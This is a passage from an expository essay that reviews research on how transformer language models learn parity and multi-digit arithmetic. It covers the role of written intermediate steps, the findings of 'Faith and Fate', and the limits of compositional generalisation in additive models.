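Hahn and Rofin prove that written steps keep sensitivity bounded for every task that a finite-state machine can solve in one pass over its input. In their experiments, sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits when the model wrote running parities. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) proves that such steps also exponentially reduce the number of training examples needed to learn parity.

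Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derive an upper bound on the error on new strings. The bound depends on the number and order of the Fourier terms. For parity, it grows linearly with string length if the model writes intermediate steps and exponentially if it doesn't. A high upper bound doesn't prove that the error is high, and the result assumes a learner that finds sufficiently flat solutions. But it is consistent with the other results, in which parity is easier with intermediate steps.

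### *Faith and Fate*

In 2023, it was unclear whether written steps would be enough for harder tasks. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, on choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum, and on Einstein's puzzle, in which clues determine who lives in which house and with which pet. ChatGPT multiplied three-digit numbers correctly only 55% of the time and GPT-4 only 59%, and accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger problems.

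After further training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones. Training it on written steps had the same result.

Multiplication is less interactive than these failures suggest, at least if one treats the product as a number. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two factors, counted from the right starting at 0, the product is

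Σ 10^(i + j) × aᵢ × bⱼ

which contains only pairwise products. For two random four-digit numbers, with leading zeros allowed, main effects of the eight digits account for 86% of the variance, and pairs account for the rest. The written digits of the answer are different because of carrying. The last digit depends on only two input digits, but the fourth from the right depends on all eight.

Dziri and colleagues used this unevenness to predict which parts of an answer a model would get right without doing the whole calculation. The last digit of the product follows from the last digits of the factors, and the first digit correlates strongly with the first digits of the factors. The models had learned these patterns.

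The paper's best-known claim is that the models matched familiar sub-computations instead of applying a general method. For each intermediate value, Dziri and colleagues checked whether the full chain of steps leading to it occurred in the training data. These chains appeared there much more often for problems the model solved than for those it got wrong. This correlation is suggestive, but frequent chains may also be easier.

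They also argued that errors must accumulate. If each step is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a calculation with 100 steps is right only 37% of the time. But the argument depends on the error rate at each step and on the model rarely recovering from a mistake. If each step is right with probability 0.9999, the same calculation succeeds 99% of the time, and a model that checks its work can do better.

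### What later models can do

Models trained to reason at length soon solved many of these problems. In *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o1 multiplied five-digit numbers correctly in all 30 attempts, although DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, got only four right. *ZebraLogic* (2025) found that the best model without extended reasoning solved 4% of large Einstein-type puzzles. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 88% of the puzzles in that class, according to *MultiZebraLogic* (2025). The model did worse on that paper's own puzzles, which included irrelevant clues. Five such clues lowered its accuracy by about 15 percentage points on one size of puzzle.

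Models remained unreliable at long calculations for longer. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) asked models to add numbers of up to 100 digits, and accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Carrying mistakes and misaligned digits accounted for 63% of GPT-5's errors and 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's.

By autumn 2026, some language models made errors only on much larger problems. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten language models on 220 problems, made up of sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three got every product right and made mistakes only in sums of 300- or 1,000-digit numbers. The prediction that models of this kind would fail at multiplication as the numbers grew has not held up for numbers of up to 20 digits.

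The weaker claim, that familiarity helps, has held up better. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight reasoning models 32 attempts at each problem, with numbers of up to ten digits. The models solved every addition problem in base 10 at least once, but on average they left 40% of the multiplication problems in base 7 unsolved. Long multiplication works the same way in both bases, but people rarely write about base 7.

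Larger models also seem to rely less on memory. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) found that small Qwen2.5 models were clearly more accurate on multiplications that appear in typical training text. Larger models made errors that looked more like those of people doing long multiplication, such as being off by exactly 10 or having trouble with carries.

Writing out steps takes computation. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) found that leading models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for one difficult calculation. Without extended reasoning, the models did poorly on multiplication and division.

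### New combinations of familiar parts

Matching familiar steps can work well if the steps are small enough. Mohsenvand trained the very small model Qwen3.5-0.8B to do arithmetic on a grid managed by a conventional program. At each step, the program shows the model three cells, which for addition are two digits and a carry. Each digit cell can also be blank, so addition has 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 cases. All the procedures together, including long multiplication and division, need 2,446 cases.

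The model gets every case right, and Mohsenvand proves that it therefore makes no mistakes on numbers of any length, as long as the surrounding program is correct. In fANOVA terms, each output is a function of order at most three, regardless of the numbers' length. The proof requires each step to depend only on the three cells. If a step can also read all the earlier steps, as in ordinary chain of thought, no finite set of tests gives this guarantee.

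A model that answers in one go faces combinations it has never seen. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, work out what happens in kernel models, which keep a fixed representation of the input and learn only how to weight its features. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. For a new input, such a model can only add up one value for each component and one for each combination of components that occurred together in training. With two components, its output for a new pair is

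f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂)

The model can still memorise any interaction in the training data, but it can't extend that interaction to new pairs.

This rules out some simple reasoning. Suppose A and C belong to one group and D and F to another, and the model must say whether two items belong to the same group, with a positive output for "yes". If all the pairs below are new, it needs

f₁(A) + f₂(C) > 0 and f₁(D) + f₂(F) > 0

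f₁(A) + f₂(F) < 0 and f₁(D) + f₂(C) < 0

Adding up the first line gives a positive total, and adding up the second gives a negative one. Both totals consist of the same four values, so no such model exists.

Models can still generalise on some tasks that involve interactions. In one such task, a context determines which of two features gives the answer. With uniformly random binary inputs, additive terms account for half of this function's variance and pairwise terms for the other half. A model that has seen each feature in each context can generalise to new combinations of all three, because each interaction involves only the context and one feature.

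A model can give wrong answers for new inputs even when the task is purely additive. When it learns to add two hidden values, it also stores part of each training answer as a memory of that particular pair, and this part is missing for new pairs. In one example, the representation gave 20% of its weight to pairs, and every training pair contained at least one zero. The model then returned two thirds of the correct sum for every new pair, so it gave about 4.7 for 3 + 4.

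Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same shrinkage in three kinds of image-recognition network, including a transformer, and sums of this kind predicted the networks' responses well. They did not test language models, and the restriction may not apply to networks that change their internal representations during training.

Running parities avoid the problem. A string of 100 bits almost certainly did not appear in training, but each step depends only on the previous parity and the next bit. These have four possible combinations, all of which appear in the first few training examples.

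### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A low additive share can lead to three different claims:

- **The task is interactive:** the correct answer depends on combinations of inputs.
- **The model's function is interactive:** the model's actual output depends on combinations of inputs.
- **The computation is indivisible:** nobody can split what happens inside the model into steps that people understand.

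A model can have fewer or more interactions than its task. A transformer that has failed to learn parity and always outputs 0 has no interactions, although parity consists entirely of them. The task was additive for the networks that partly memorised their training pairs, yet those networks had interactions.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied a small transformer that multiplies four-digit numbers without writing any steps. Ordinary training on questions and answers gave an accuracy below 1%, even with a larger network. The model learned the digits at both ends of the product but never the four in the middle. A two-layer model reached 100% accuracy when they trained it with written steps and gradually removed them until it wrote only the answer.

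The middle digits of the answer depend on all eight input digits, but the calculation inside this model has recognisable parts. In the first layer, attention heads each pick out a pair of digits, and the model stores information about their product at an earlier position in the text. In the second layer, heads collect the products needed for the next digit. The quantity that ties them together is

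ĉₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from the previous digit

The digit to write is the remainder after dividing the running sum ĉₖ by 10, and the next carry is the whole-number part of the quotient. A linear function of the activations predicted ĉₖ much better in the successful model than in the one with ordinary training. When Bai and colleagues gave a model an added objective that trained it to predict ĉₖ, it learned multiplication without seeing written steps.

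*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to writing the digits in a single line. If the products of digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough.

Written steps do not settle the third claim either, because a model may not use what it writes. In one of Dziri and colleagues' tests, on multiplying four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of the correct answers followed at least one mistake in the written calculation. Those answers can't have come from carrying out the written steps correctly.

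Testing whether the model uses its written steps requires changing a running parity so that it disagrees with the bits before it. In correct transcripts the two always agree, so decomposing the model's behaviour on those transcripts can't show which it uses. Suppose someone changes the third running parity for 1011 from 0 to 1 and lets the model continue. The model will finish with 0 if it relies on the written parity, and with 1 if it counts the bits again.
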